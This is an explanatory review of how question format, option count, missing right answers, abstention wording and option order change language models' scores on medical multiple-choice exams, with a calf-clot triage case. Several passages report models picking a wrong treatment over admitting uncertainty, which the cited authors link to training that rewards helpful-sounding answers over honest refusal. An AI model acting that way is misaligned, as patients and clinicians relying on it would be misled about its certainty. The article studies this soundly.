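# How question format and dialogue context change language models' answers to multiple-choice medical questions

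## How a multiple-choice medical question is put to a language model and scored

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many people now ask them health questions, and hospitals and regulators want to know how far to rely on the answers. To find out, researchers usually give a model hundreds or thousands of multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical licensing and entrance exams, and count how many it gets right.

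A language model's answer to a multiple-choice medical question depends on more than the patient's condition. Researchers have varied the number of options, their order, the wording of the wrong ones and the text around the question while keeping the medical content the same, and the models' answers changed. Understanding these experiments requires some terminology and a basic idea of how answers are scored.

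### One case in three forms

Here is a short case in exam form.

> A 46-year-old man has had pain and swelling in his left calf for two days. He had a knee operation three weeks ago. He has no chest pain and is not short of breath. What should he do next?
>
> A. Rest at home with the leg raised
>
> B. See his family doctor within two weeks
>
> C. Have a doctor examine him today
>
> D. Call an ambulance now
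>
> Answer with one letter only.

The best answer is C. A swollen calf soon after surgery may mean a blood clot in a deep vein, which needs to be checked the same day. Without chest symptoms, it does not usually need an ambulance.

The second form is the same text without the four options and the last line. The model then has to reply in its own words, with what researchers call a free-text answer. The third form is a message that the man might type himself:

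> Hi, 46M. My left calf has been sore for two days and it's fatter than the other one. I had my knee done three weeks ago so I've mostly been on the sofa, probably just pulled something getting up. Breathing's fine, no chest pain. Do I need to do anything about it?

In the exam form, the description and the question together make up the stem. A short description of a patient used as a test case is also called a vignette. C is the gold label, the answer that the test writers count as correct, and A, B and D are distractors, wrong answers meant to look plausible. The letters count as a separate part because a researcher can move "Have a doctor examine him today" from C to A without changing its wording. The last line is a forced letter, an instruction to answer with exactly one option letter. The forced letter and the option list belong to the answer scaffold, the instructions around a case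 that fix how the model must answer. Some scaffolds also require a particular layout or forbid the model to ask questions. Everything else is surrounding text, such as the man's theory about a pulled muscle or an earlier conversation.

Switching from the exam form to the message changes nearly all of these at once, so if a model picks C in the exam and then tells the man to rest his leg, nobody can tell which change was responsible. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) avoided this by changing one thing at a time. They gave GPT-4.1-mini exam cases without options, then in separate runs restored the options, rewrote the case in the first person, or added a sentence expressing worry.

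### Three ways of reading an answer

The simplest method is to let the model write a reply and have a small program search it for the letter, using patterns such as "(C)" or "Answer: C". Researchers differ in how they treat replies that match no pattern. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test about teaching children to read, uses six patterns, passes unmatched replies to a second model and drops any that are still unreadable from the count. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, mark unreadable answers as wrong. If a model gives 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 unreadable ones, its accuracy is 89% when the unreadable answers are dropped and 80% when they are marked wrong.

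A researcher can also score a model by its probabilities instead of its written answer. At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), so the researcher can take the most probable of A, B, C and D as the answer. For medical exam questions, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) rescales the letters' probabilities so that they add up to one. Models that reason before answering first get up to 512 tokens to do so, and the probabilities come from the position right after "Answer:". The gap between the top two options' probabilities also gives a rough measure of confidence. A variant of this method scores the words of each option instead of its letter, and *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) reports that results vary with the scoring method.

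The letter a model rates most probable can differ from the one it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.2% for the larger Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a general collection of exam questions. The smaller model often opened with a word such as "Sure" or refused to answer, so the probabilities at the first position poorly predicted its eventual choice. Its accuracy was 34.9% by first-letter probability and 41.0% by written answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) found a wider gap for Gemma 7B, with 30.2% accuracy by first-letter probability and 50.8% by written answer. These models are old, and their percentages should not be applied to models of late 2026.

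A newer comparison by Yang and colleagues mixes the effect of answer format with that of reasoning. They tested what they call System 1 models, which return a probability for every option and write nothing. On the same 100 exam questions, GPT-6 Luna Decisions had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each correct letter) of 0.90, and GPT-6 Luna, which writes its answer, had 0.97. Most of that gap probably comes from reasoning. Two other models in the study, Clef and Clef-flash, were about as accurate as their underlying models when those also gave only option probabilities, but less accurate when the underlying models could reason first.

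Free-text answers have no letter to find, so a judge has to read each one and decide whether it is correct or which category it belongs to. The judge can be a person but is far more often another model. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5, which compared each free-text answer with the gold label under one fixed set of instructions. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. For the harder cases, a licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 verdicts and agreed with 49. That is reassuring, but 50 verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent, and a physician would have been a better choice. In the calf case, a judge might have to decide whether the reply "Get to A&E today and don't drive yourself" counts as C or D, which affects the score even though it hardly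 matters for the man's safety.

### The question sets and current scores

Five sets of questions account for most of the experiments on format.

- MedQA comes from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Its test part has 1,273 questions with four options, typically a patient's case followed by a question about diagnosis or treatment.
- MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. A typical question asks for one fact from one of 21 subjects. The gold labels of the official test part are secret, so researchers generally use the validation part.
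- MedBullets has 308 cases written for doctors preparing for the later steps of the US exam. Every case exists in a four-option and a five-option version.
- MedXpertQA aims at expert level. Its text part has 2,450 questions, each with ten options.
- JAMA Clinical Challenges are complicated real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, turned into a test set.

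Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on the first three sets on September 23 and 24, 2026. Accuracy on MedQA ranged from 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to 94.7% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. They give 60% as the human pass mark and 87% as the score of human experts. On MedMCQA the best models reached 83.8%, below the experts' 90%. *Sage-Med* (2026), a November paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives scores for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol, which it used as a comparison.

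| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedBullets, four options | MedXpertQA, text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 58.4% | 57.4% | – | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 68.8% | 72.3% | – | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% | – | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% | – | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| GPT-6.2-Sol | 96.6% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 61.3% | *Sage-Med* |

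MedQA scores now barely distinguish the leading models. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *MedQA* leaderboard because scores have levelled off. In April 2026, o1, a model from 2024, still held the top place with 96.5%. GPT-6.2-Sol's 96.6% is practically the same, especially since different teams tested the two models.

Some answers scored as wrong may reflect errors in the answer key. Among their 3,076 questions, which also included yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 that all twelve of their main models got wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the answer key for all 107 questions and judged 65 of the answers wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician checked these judgments, and models that learned from similar text can share mistakes, so the findings are a reason to review the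 answer key but don't prove it wrong. MedQA is cleaner than the rest of the collection, with only 12 of the 107 questions.

### The correction for guessing

A model that picks letters at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The standard correction removes that advantage. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

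accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

The twelve main models of Nananukul and Kejriwal averaged 82.3% on the 2,576 four-option questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets. The correction turns this into (0.823 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 76%. In other words, the models would know 76% of the answers and pick up another 6 percentage points by luck. (Percentage points are the unit for the difference between two percentages: a fall from 80% to 70% is 10 points.)

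When questions have different numbers of options, one can apply the formula to each question and average the results. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand works of art, does this. A right answer then earns 1 point, a wrong answer to a four-option question loses a third of a point, and random guessing averages zero.

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks blindly, but neither people nor models take exams that way. If a model can always rule out two of the four options when it does not know the answer, its guesses succeed half the time, and the same 82.3% corresponds to knowing only about 65%. The correction can also take off too much, because a model whose errors all come from firmly held false beliefs has no lucky guesses to subtract. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) adds that clues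 in the options can lead a model to the right letter without the knowledge that the question is supposed to test. The formula ignores such clues, and they may matter a lot, since the twelve models' average fell to 50.9%, far below the corrected 76%, when Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options.

Other scoring rules discourage guessing, for example by subtracting points for wrong answers and letting the model decline to answer. Evaluations of language models rarely use such rules.

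### Accuracy and safety

The calf question tests triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. Ordinary scoring gives A, B and D zero, although these mistakes could affect the man very differently. A and B are under-triage, meaning less urgent care than the gold label, and could leave a clot untreated until part of it reaches his lungs. D is over-triage, and would mean an ambulance trip and some hours in an emergency department.

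Two models can have the same accuracy, with or without the correction for guessing, but not be equally safe. For example, each might get 80 of 100 triage cases right, but one under-triages 18 patients and over-triages 2, while the other does the reverse. A test made up entirely of emergencies also cannot detect a model that sends everyone to hospital, because over-triage is impossible when the gold label is the most urgent option.

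Published results often omit the direction of the errors. Yang and colleagues report that, on 1,267 emergency department cases, triage nurses chose the right urgency level 85% of the time and the best of their four System 1 models did so 56% of the time. A hospital cannot work out from the 56% figure how many of the patients the model misjudged would have waited too long.

A score can even rise while something important gets worse. Li and colleagues took real patients' messages and rewrote them as neutral medical descriptions, then asked several frontier models for lists of possible diagnoses. After the rewriting, a larger share of the listed diagnoses was plausible. The lists also became shorter, and they missed more of the likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones that a doctor must not overlook. Anyone who had measured only plausibility would have recorded an improvement. (Other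 language models drew up the reference lists, and clinicians checked samples, so the exact sizes of these shifts deserve some caution.)

"Safe" must be defined in terms of particular errors and a particular use. A test makes a model look safer than it is if harmful errors are rarer in the test than when people bring the same kinds of problem to the model in ordinary use, and less safe than it is if they are more common. The same test can do both if it understates under-triage and overstates over-triage.

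In the calf case, the multiple-choice format could make the model look either safer or less safe than it is. Option C suggests a same-day examination, which the model might not have suggested on its own to a man who blames his sofa for his symptoms. If so, the format makes the model look too safe. But a model that must answer with a letter can't ask whether he has had a clot before, or tell him to call an ambulance if he becomes breathless. If it would have done so in conversation, the format makes it look less safe than it is. Critics raised this kind of objection to a study of emergency triage by ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service.

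## The number of options, and what happens when none of them is right

Suppose a researcher cuts the calf question to two options, resting at home and seeing a doctor today. A model that guesses at random will now be right half the time instead of a quarter. The question also becomes easier for a model with some knowledge of blood clots, because it no longer requires judging whether the patient needs an ambulance. Both effects raise accuracy, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't separate them.

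### Lost luck and added competition

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions, each with one right answer and three distractors. It reliably answers 70 correctly and picks at random on another 20. On the last 10, it ranks the right answer above two of the distractors but below the third. In the calf case, such a model would identify a possible clot and rule out both resting at home and waiting two weeks, but choose the ambulance, which is an excessive response.

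If the model sees only the right answer and one of the weaker distractors, it correctly answers the 70 questions it knows, the 10 on which it is half-informed, and half of the 20 on which it guesses, for an accuracy of 90%. With all four options, it still gets the 70 right, but it guesses correctly on only a quarter of the 20 and picks the strong distractor on all 10 half-informed questions, so accuracy falls to 75%. Of the 15-point drop, 5 points come from the lower odds of guessing correctly and 10 from the strong distractor.

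Here, the score corrected for guessing falls from (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50, or 80%, with two options to (0.75 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 67%, with four. If fewer lucky guesses fully explained the drop in the raw score, the corrected score would be the same for any number of options.

Readers can also estimate the effect of guessing from a published two-option error rate. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, half its guesses are wrong with two options, so it guesses on twice as many questions as it gets wrong. With four options, three quarters of its guesses are wrong, so its accuracy should fall by half the two-option error rate. Any further fall needs another explanation. In the example, the two-option error rate is 10%, so guessing accounts for 5 points of the fall.

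### One, two and three distractors

Guo and colleagues ran this experiment on a large scale for *CLEAR*. They took questions from MedMCQA, MedQA and the JAMA Clinical Challenges and showed each one with the right answer and one, two or three randomly drawn distractors (or four for MedQA, because they used its five-option version). Fifteen of their 17 models were open, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each set and the OpenAI models 400. Every model answered once directly, with a single token, and once after writing out its reasoning. Together with the experiments on missing answers described below, this took over 2.6 million model runs.

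Accuracy fell with every added distractor. The average across the 17 models answering directly went from 74.6% with one distractor to 59.3% with three on MedMCQA, from 76.6% to 62.0% on MedQA, and from 71.1% to 52.5% on the JAMA cases. The table lists the drop in percentage points for each added distractor. The last column uses the shortcut above to show how much of the total JAMA drop is not explained by the lower chance of guessing correctly.

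| Model | MedMCQA: 2nd, 3rd distractor | MedQA: 2nd, 3rd, 4th distractor | JAMA: 2nd, 3rd distractor | JAMA: fall beyond lost luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.5, 6.6 | 16.1, 6.4, 4.7 | 15.8, 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.3, 5.3 | 14.4, 7.3, 6.8 | 14.3, 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3, 4.2 | 6.2, 4.0, 4.2 | 11.5, 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.6, 6.7 | 7.1, 4.0, 4.6 | 10.5, 7.0 | 6.9 |
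| GPT-4o | 5.2, 4.0 | 1.0, 4.3, 2.7 | 7.2, 6.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7, 2.5 | 2.3, 1.0, 1.7 | 6.2, 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Average of all 17 | 9.2, 6.1 | 9.1, 5.5, 4.6 | 11.8, 6.8 | 4.2 |

Larger models lose less accuracy when distractors are added, and Guo and colleagues conclude that they resist distractors better, but much of the difference is due to chance. A model that guesses blindly on every question loses 16.7 points when a second distractor is added (from 1/2 to 1/3) and 8.3 points when a third is added (from 1/3 to 1/4). Gemma 3 1B lost 15.8 and 8.3 points on the JAMA cases because it was mostly guessing even with one distractor, not because the competing diagnoses misled it. GPT-5.2 guesses less, and chance explains less than half of its 11.5-point fall on the same cases. After subtracting the effect of chance, the larger models lost more accuracy on those cases than the smallest ones did,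 presumably because a distractor can only mislead a model on questions it would otherwise have known how to answer.

The effect of competition between options also depends on the questions. The drop in accuracy beyond that expected from fewer lucky guesses averaged 2.6 points on MedMCQA and 2.9 on MedQA (both from two options to four), against 4.2 on the JAMA cases. For GPT-5.2 on MedQA, it was only about 1 point. The question in the JAMA cases is "What would you do next?", and several of the options are usually things a sensible doctor might do at some stage. These estimates are rough because, like the correction for guessing, they assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses. With 400 questions per set, the figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 could also easily be off by 2 or 3 points.

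Having models write out their reasoning before answering had mixed effects. With three distractors, it raised accuracy for 12 of the 17 models on MedQA, 10 on MedMCQA and 7 on the JAMA cases. The average changes were small, with gains of 0.7 points on MedQA and 0.6 on MedMCQA and a loss of 2.0 on the JAMA cases. Some models changed much more. Llama 3.2 1B gained 10.2 points on the JAMA cases, while Qwen 3 8B lost 19.1 there and 29.8 on MedQA. Each added distractor lowered accuracy by about the same amount with or without written reasoning.

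Written reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's score by 10.0 points on MedMCQA, 11.5 on MedQA and 13.2 on the JAMA cases. Yang and colleagues' comparison of two versions of GPT-6 Luna, described in the previous section, suggested the opposite effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that models overthink simple factual questions and that the JAMA cases differ from their training text, but neither idea explains a loss on MedQA, where most models gained. The cause may be something simpler, such as the wording of the prompt or a program that picked the wrong letter out of a long reply. Guo and colleagues could extract a letter from nearly every reply, but it may not always have been the intended one. Until someone repeats the test, it would be rash to conclude that reasoning harms strong models' performance on medical questions.

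### Eleven options, and twenty-six

Three distractors are few compared with the possible diagnoses for a real patient. If the number of options itself reduced accuracy, much longer lists should reduce it much more.

Outside medicine, the evidence on adding options is mixed. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, compared 5 options with 11 on 300 school arithmetic problems and 300 small logic puzzles. The last option was always "Something else". When that option was never the right answer, Gemma 7B scored 21.7 points lower with the longer list on the arithmetic and 26.0 points lower on the puzzles. GPT-3.5 scored 12.0 points lower on the arithmetic and 1.7 lower on the puzzles. GPT-4o's score did not drop on the arithmetic and dropped 3.0 points on the puzzles. In one of the other set-ups, GPT-3.5 scored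 7.7 points higher with 11 options than with 5.

Extra options might not affect a good model on arithmetic questions. GPT-4o can work out that the answer is 42 and then look for 42 in the list, and six more wrong numbers don't make this harder. Song and colleagues checked the written working by hand and found that GPT-4o's was correct equally often with 5 and 11 options. But medical questions often ask for the *best* next step, which a model can't determine before it reads the options. All five models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

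A medical experiment with even longer lists supports the idea that irrelevant options do little harm to a strong model. In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) took exam questions that the models had already answered correctly and padded them to 26 options with answers from unrelated MedQA questions. (These details come from the August 2025 preprint; the final version appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in December.) The large models, including OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, mostly kept their answers, though there were some losses among those without built-in reasoning. The small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, changed their answers far more often, but many of them did so even when the researchers only shuffled the original options, so the length of the list can't be the only cause.

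Someone who wants to make a test harder for a strong model should add one tempting wrong answer before adding twenty silly ones.

### When the right answer is missing

So far the right answer has always been among the options. But a doctor's shortlist of diagnoses can lack the true one, and so can a worried patient's own list. In the second arm of *CLEAR*, Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the right answer to every question with "None of the above" and instructed the models to choose it after ruling out everything else. "None of the above" is an abstention option, meaning one that rejects the other options or admits uncertainty. The abstention rate is the share of questions on which a model picks such an option.

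Every model did worse at this than at finding the right answer. The table shows both results for the JAMA cases with three distractors, where random guessing would score 25% in either column.

| Model | Accuracy, right answer present | Abstention rate, right answer missing | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.4 |
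| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 42.5% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 31.7% | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 50.7% | 25.2% | 25.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60.7% | 34.4% | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 52.5% | 26.0% | 26.5 |

GPT-5.2 chose a wrong treatment or test in about half of these cases, and GPT-4o did so in 70%. The exam questions were easier to reject. With three distractors, GPT-5.2 abstained on 74.0% of MedQA questions but only 51.5% of MedMCQA questions.

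Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and abstention the *humility deficit* and report that it widens as models grow. In the Gemma family it widens from 23.2 to 39.2 points, but the 27-billion-parameter model also abstains more often than the smallest one, and the gap grows because accuracy rises faster. The Llama family gives stronger evidence of a worrying trend, because the 70-billion-parameter model picked a wrong option more often than the 8-billion one (68.3% against 57.5%) despite its greater medical knowledge. In the Qwen 3 family the gap hardly changes with size. Guo and colleagues also write that GPT-5.2 combined the highest accuracy with the lowest abstention rate, but in their own results for the JAMA cases it has the highest abstention rate of all 17 models, and its gap is smaller than GPT-4o's. These results don't show that bigger or newer models are generally less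 humble.

Some of the gap also comes from the task itself. A model can find the right answer by ranking it above the alternatives, but to choose "None of the above" it has to reject every alternative. GPT-5.2 rejected a single distractor in 83.8% of the JAMA cases. If it judged three distractors independently and equally well, it would reject all of them in 0.838³, or about 59%, of the cases. The actual figure was lower, at 50.7%, but having more distractors to reject would by itself account for most of the drop from 83.8%. This helps explain why the model's abstention rate fell by 33.1 points between one distractor and three, while its accuracy fell by only 11.5 points.

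Written reasoning improved abstention more than it improved accuracy. It raised the average abstention rate by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases, but most of the gap remained.

### "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

Guo and colleagues then changed the wording of the abstention option. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Most of the other models also chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often. Even with only one distractor, the 17 models chose "I need assistance" in an average of 36% of cases, less than the 50% expected from random choice.

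They think all three options let a model avoid committing to a wrong answer, so a cautious model should choose them equally often. They suspect that models avoid wordings that give them less authority, and they attribute this to training on human ratings, which may reward an answer that sounds helpful over an honest refusal. They did not test either explanation.

Part of the difference may have a more innocent explanation. A model might work out that the man with the swollen calf needs an examination today, then find only "rest", "two weeks" and "ambulance" in the list. "None of the above" is then true, while "I don't know" is false, because the model has identified the right answer. It is less clear what "I need assistance" would mean. A model that takes the options literally might well rank them as GPT-5.2 did. Still, if it does not choose "I don't know", it can only choose a wrong treatment,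 and one would hope that a doctor in that position would make the awkward admission instead. The change of wording moved GPT-5.2 to a wrong treatment in about a quarter of the cases.

In another test, Guo and colleagues offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know". They told the models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every other option, and "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to decide. On average, the models chose "I don't know" on only 8% of MedMCQA questions, 9% of MedQA questions and 5% of JAMA cases, and chose a wrong medical option on 63%, 52% and 71% respectively. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" on fewer than 1% of questions in every set.

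The abstract of *CLEAR* reports that just including "I don't know" increases the selection of wrong answers, but the detailed results are more mixed. On the JAMA cases, four of the 17 models moved some of their answers from the other options to "I don't know", as one would hope. The rest either chose "None of the above" more often and made fewer wrong choices, or chose it less often and made more. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its rate of wrong choices rose 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell 2 points on MedQA. With written reasoning, the rate fell 6 points on the JAMA cases and rose 7 on MedQA. A change of 3 points on 400 questions is 12 questions, so the smaller changes may be noise.

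The largest effects appeared in four small models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest versions of Qwen 2.5. When these models wrote out their reasoning, adding an "I don't know" option raised their wrong choices on the exam questions by 10 to 30 points. Without written reasoning, adding the option sharply reduced their wrong choices. The experiment shows that the option rarely does what its designers want, which is to collect the answers that the model is unsure about.

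### The same test with a clinician's check

Removing the right answer from a medical question does not always make "None of the above" correct. If the best treatment is removed, the second-best may still be acceptable, and a model could reasonably pick it. Guo and colleagues do not describe checking whether any of the remaining options were acceptable.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct and confirmed it for 68 questions. One of these, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, concerns a newborn whose foot turns inward. The condition usually resolves by itself, so the original answer was "Reassurance". With that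 option replaced, a model has to reject every treatment listed to answer correctly.

Six models answered the 68 questions in both forms, reasoning step by step each time.

| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Fall in points | 95% interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | 2.7 to 18.9 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | 10.8 to 29.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 | 17.6 to 39.2 |
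| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 | 24.3 to 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 | 28.4 to 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | 27.0 to 51.4 |

(The running text of the article assigns three of these falls to different models, but only the figures shown here fit its counts of right answers. The interval bounds are all whole multiples of 1/74, so Bedi and colleagues may have calculated them on a slightly larger set of questions.)

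DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models with built-in reasoning, lost much less accuracy than the other four. This suggests that training a model to reason helps it reject a list with no right answer, but only two such models were tested, and they differ from the rest in other ways too.

GPT-4o chose the abstention option on 48.5% of the questions that the clinician had approved, compared with 59.0% of the unchecked MedQA questions with three distractors in *CLEAR*. If faulty questions had caused most of its failures in *CLEAR*, it should have done much better on the approved ones, but it scored lower. Faulty questions may still explain failures on the JAMA cases, because nobody has published a similar check of them, and a question like "What would you do next?" often has a defensible second-best answer.

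Bedi and colleagues interpret the falls in accuracy as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. They argue that a model that reasoned through the case would be just as accurate, because the medicine has not changed. That standard is too strict, because the task has changed from comparing options to rejecting all of them. Memory of the exam would not clearly produce this failure either, since a model that remembered "Reassurance" as the answer would have good reason to notice that it was missing. Bedi told Dolan that the study covered only 68 questions from one exam and that other ways of testing reasoning might reveal different strengths and weaknesses.

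Wen and colleagues controlled for another possible explanation, that a model picks a wrong option because it never knew the right one. They gave their five large models questions that all five had answered correctly in the original form. They removed the right answer, added "None of the above" as option E, and took the majority vote over five runs as each model's answer. All eight models in the study, large and small, still failed on a substantial share of questions, and those without built-in reasoning did worst.

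The failures became more frequent when Wen and colleagues left out option E and instead instructed the models to reply "none of the above" if no listed option was correct. Most models then did so on fewer than 40% of the questions. Both versions required the same knowledge and allowed the models to reject every answer, and differed only in whether rejection was a lettered option.

### An unfamiliar convention?

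One can object that these experiments test exam technique. Almost every multiple-choice question in a model's training data includes the right answer among its options. Students also learn to expect this, and many would pick the least bad option, especially when the question asks for the "most appropriate" step. On this view, a model that fails to choose "None of the above" is facing an unfamiliar kind of question, and its failure doesn't show that it would recommend a wrong treatment to a patient.

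Several results fit this objection. When "Something else" was the right answer to every arithmetic problem, Song and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose it only 16.7% of the time, although its written working was correct for 80% of the problems. It often calculated the right number, then chose the closest one listed. Changing the option to the more familiar "None of the above" nearly doubled its score, to 32.3%. When the model has just written down the right answer, the error comes from misunderstanding what the last option is for, rather than from ignorance or overconfidence about the arithmetic.

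Newer models also do better when told that there may be no valid answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions, screened to exclude those where a remaining option might still be valid. Models lost one point for picking a remaining option and none for abstaining. The analysis covered only questions that a model had answered correctly every time in the original form. With the penalty but no further explanation, Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked an invalid option on 31.2% of these questions. When the instructions added that the list might contain no valid answer, its rate fell to 9.1%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 23.5% to 12.8%. Doubling or halving the penalty made almost no difference.

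But unfamiliarity can't be the only cause. Even with the full explanation, and on questions they could reliably solve, GPT-5 picked an invalid option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 12.8% on the mathematics questions to 42.2% on a set of 340 questions from many subjects. Kim and Jung warn against comparing the two sets directly, since they also differ in the number of options. Yet GPT-5-mini had the same instructions both times, and if it understood the rule in mathematics, it presumably understood it in other subjects too.

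When "Something else" was always the right answer, GPT-4o chose it on 97.7% of Song and colleagues' arithmetic problems, so it can reject a list of wrong options. But it chose the equivalent option on only 48.5% of Bedi and colleagues' clinician-approved medical questions. The option's wording differed slightly between the two experiments, but that is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap.

Whether a model recognizes that none of the remaining options is right seems to depend on how wrong they look. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that read images as well as text. Asked about a picture of a dog, two models chose "None of the above" almost every time it was correct if the distractors had nothing to do with dogs, but struggled when the distractors were closer to the truth. A model can check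 whether a number is wrong in arithmetic, whereas a treatment that is wrong for one patient is often right for another, or for the same patient later.

The failure probably comes partly from a habit from exams, which better instructions can reduce, and partly from a real weakness in judging whether a plausible medical option is good enough to act on. The proportions are unknown, in part because there is no human baseline. Wen and colleagues expected people to do well on their altered questions but did not test this, and neither Bedi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues gave theirs to doctors. If experienced physicians also picked a wrong option in 30% of the altered JAMA cases, GPT-5.2's rate of 49% would look much less alarming.

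How the model is used also matters. The man with the sore calf normally types a message without a list of options, and a model can then suggest a same-day examination even if nobody has mentioned one. A model's failure to choose "None of the above" is weak evidence of how it would answer him, and a test full of such questions could make it look less safe than it is. The result is more relevant to software that makes a model choose from a fixed list of diagnoses or urgency levels. It is also relevant when the man offers his own options ("Is this a pulled muscle or just cramp?"), although he can then dispute the answer over several turns, which none of these single-question tests covers.

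Adding an abstention option to a question lowers accuracy slightly when the right answer is present. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to 500 ordinary MedQA questions. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 82.8% to 79.9% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 97.1% to 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models chose "Unknown" on at most 2.5% of the questions.

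Adding an "Unknown" option was far more disruptive on true-or-false logic questions. The three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. When Ling and colleagues removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions for which they had chosen "Unknown", compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The option's wording hardly mattered, since models also often chose "Cerulean" when it was the third option, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Guo and colleagues see a tendency to avoid abstaining in their medical results, but this is not a fixed trait of language models, which can abstain too much when a third option is added to "true" and "false".

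## The order and lettering of the options

Some of models' answers change when researchers reorder the options without rewording them. A model able to identify that the man with the swollen calf needs an examination today should choose that option whatever its position or letter.

Reordering or relettering the options can change a model's answer for three main reasons. The model may tend to choose a particular letter, such as C, or a particular place in the list, such as the last. (Many papers call both tendencies "position bias", because C is normally the third option.) It may also score two options almost equally, so that a very small change switches its answer.

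### Telling the causes apart

Shuffling the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order can't show whether a system favours a letter or a position in the list. In *PageRecall* (2026), a test of answering questions from scientific papers, a system answered 50 multiple-choice questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. It may favour the letter D or the last position, but both explanations predict the same answers when D is always last.

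The way out is to move the text and the letters independently. Here are three versions of the calf question's options.

| Place in the list | Version 1: original | Version 2: text moved | Version 3: letters moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. Rest | A. Ambulance | C. Rest |
| Second | B. Two weeks | B. Today | D. Two weeks |
| Third | C. Today | C. Rest | A. Today |
| Fourth | D. Ambulance | D. Two weeks | B. Ambulance |

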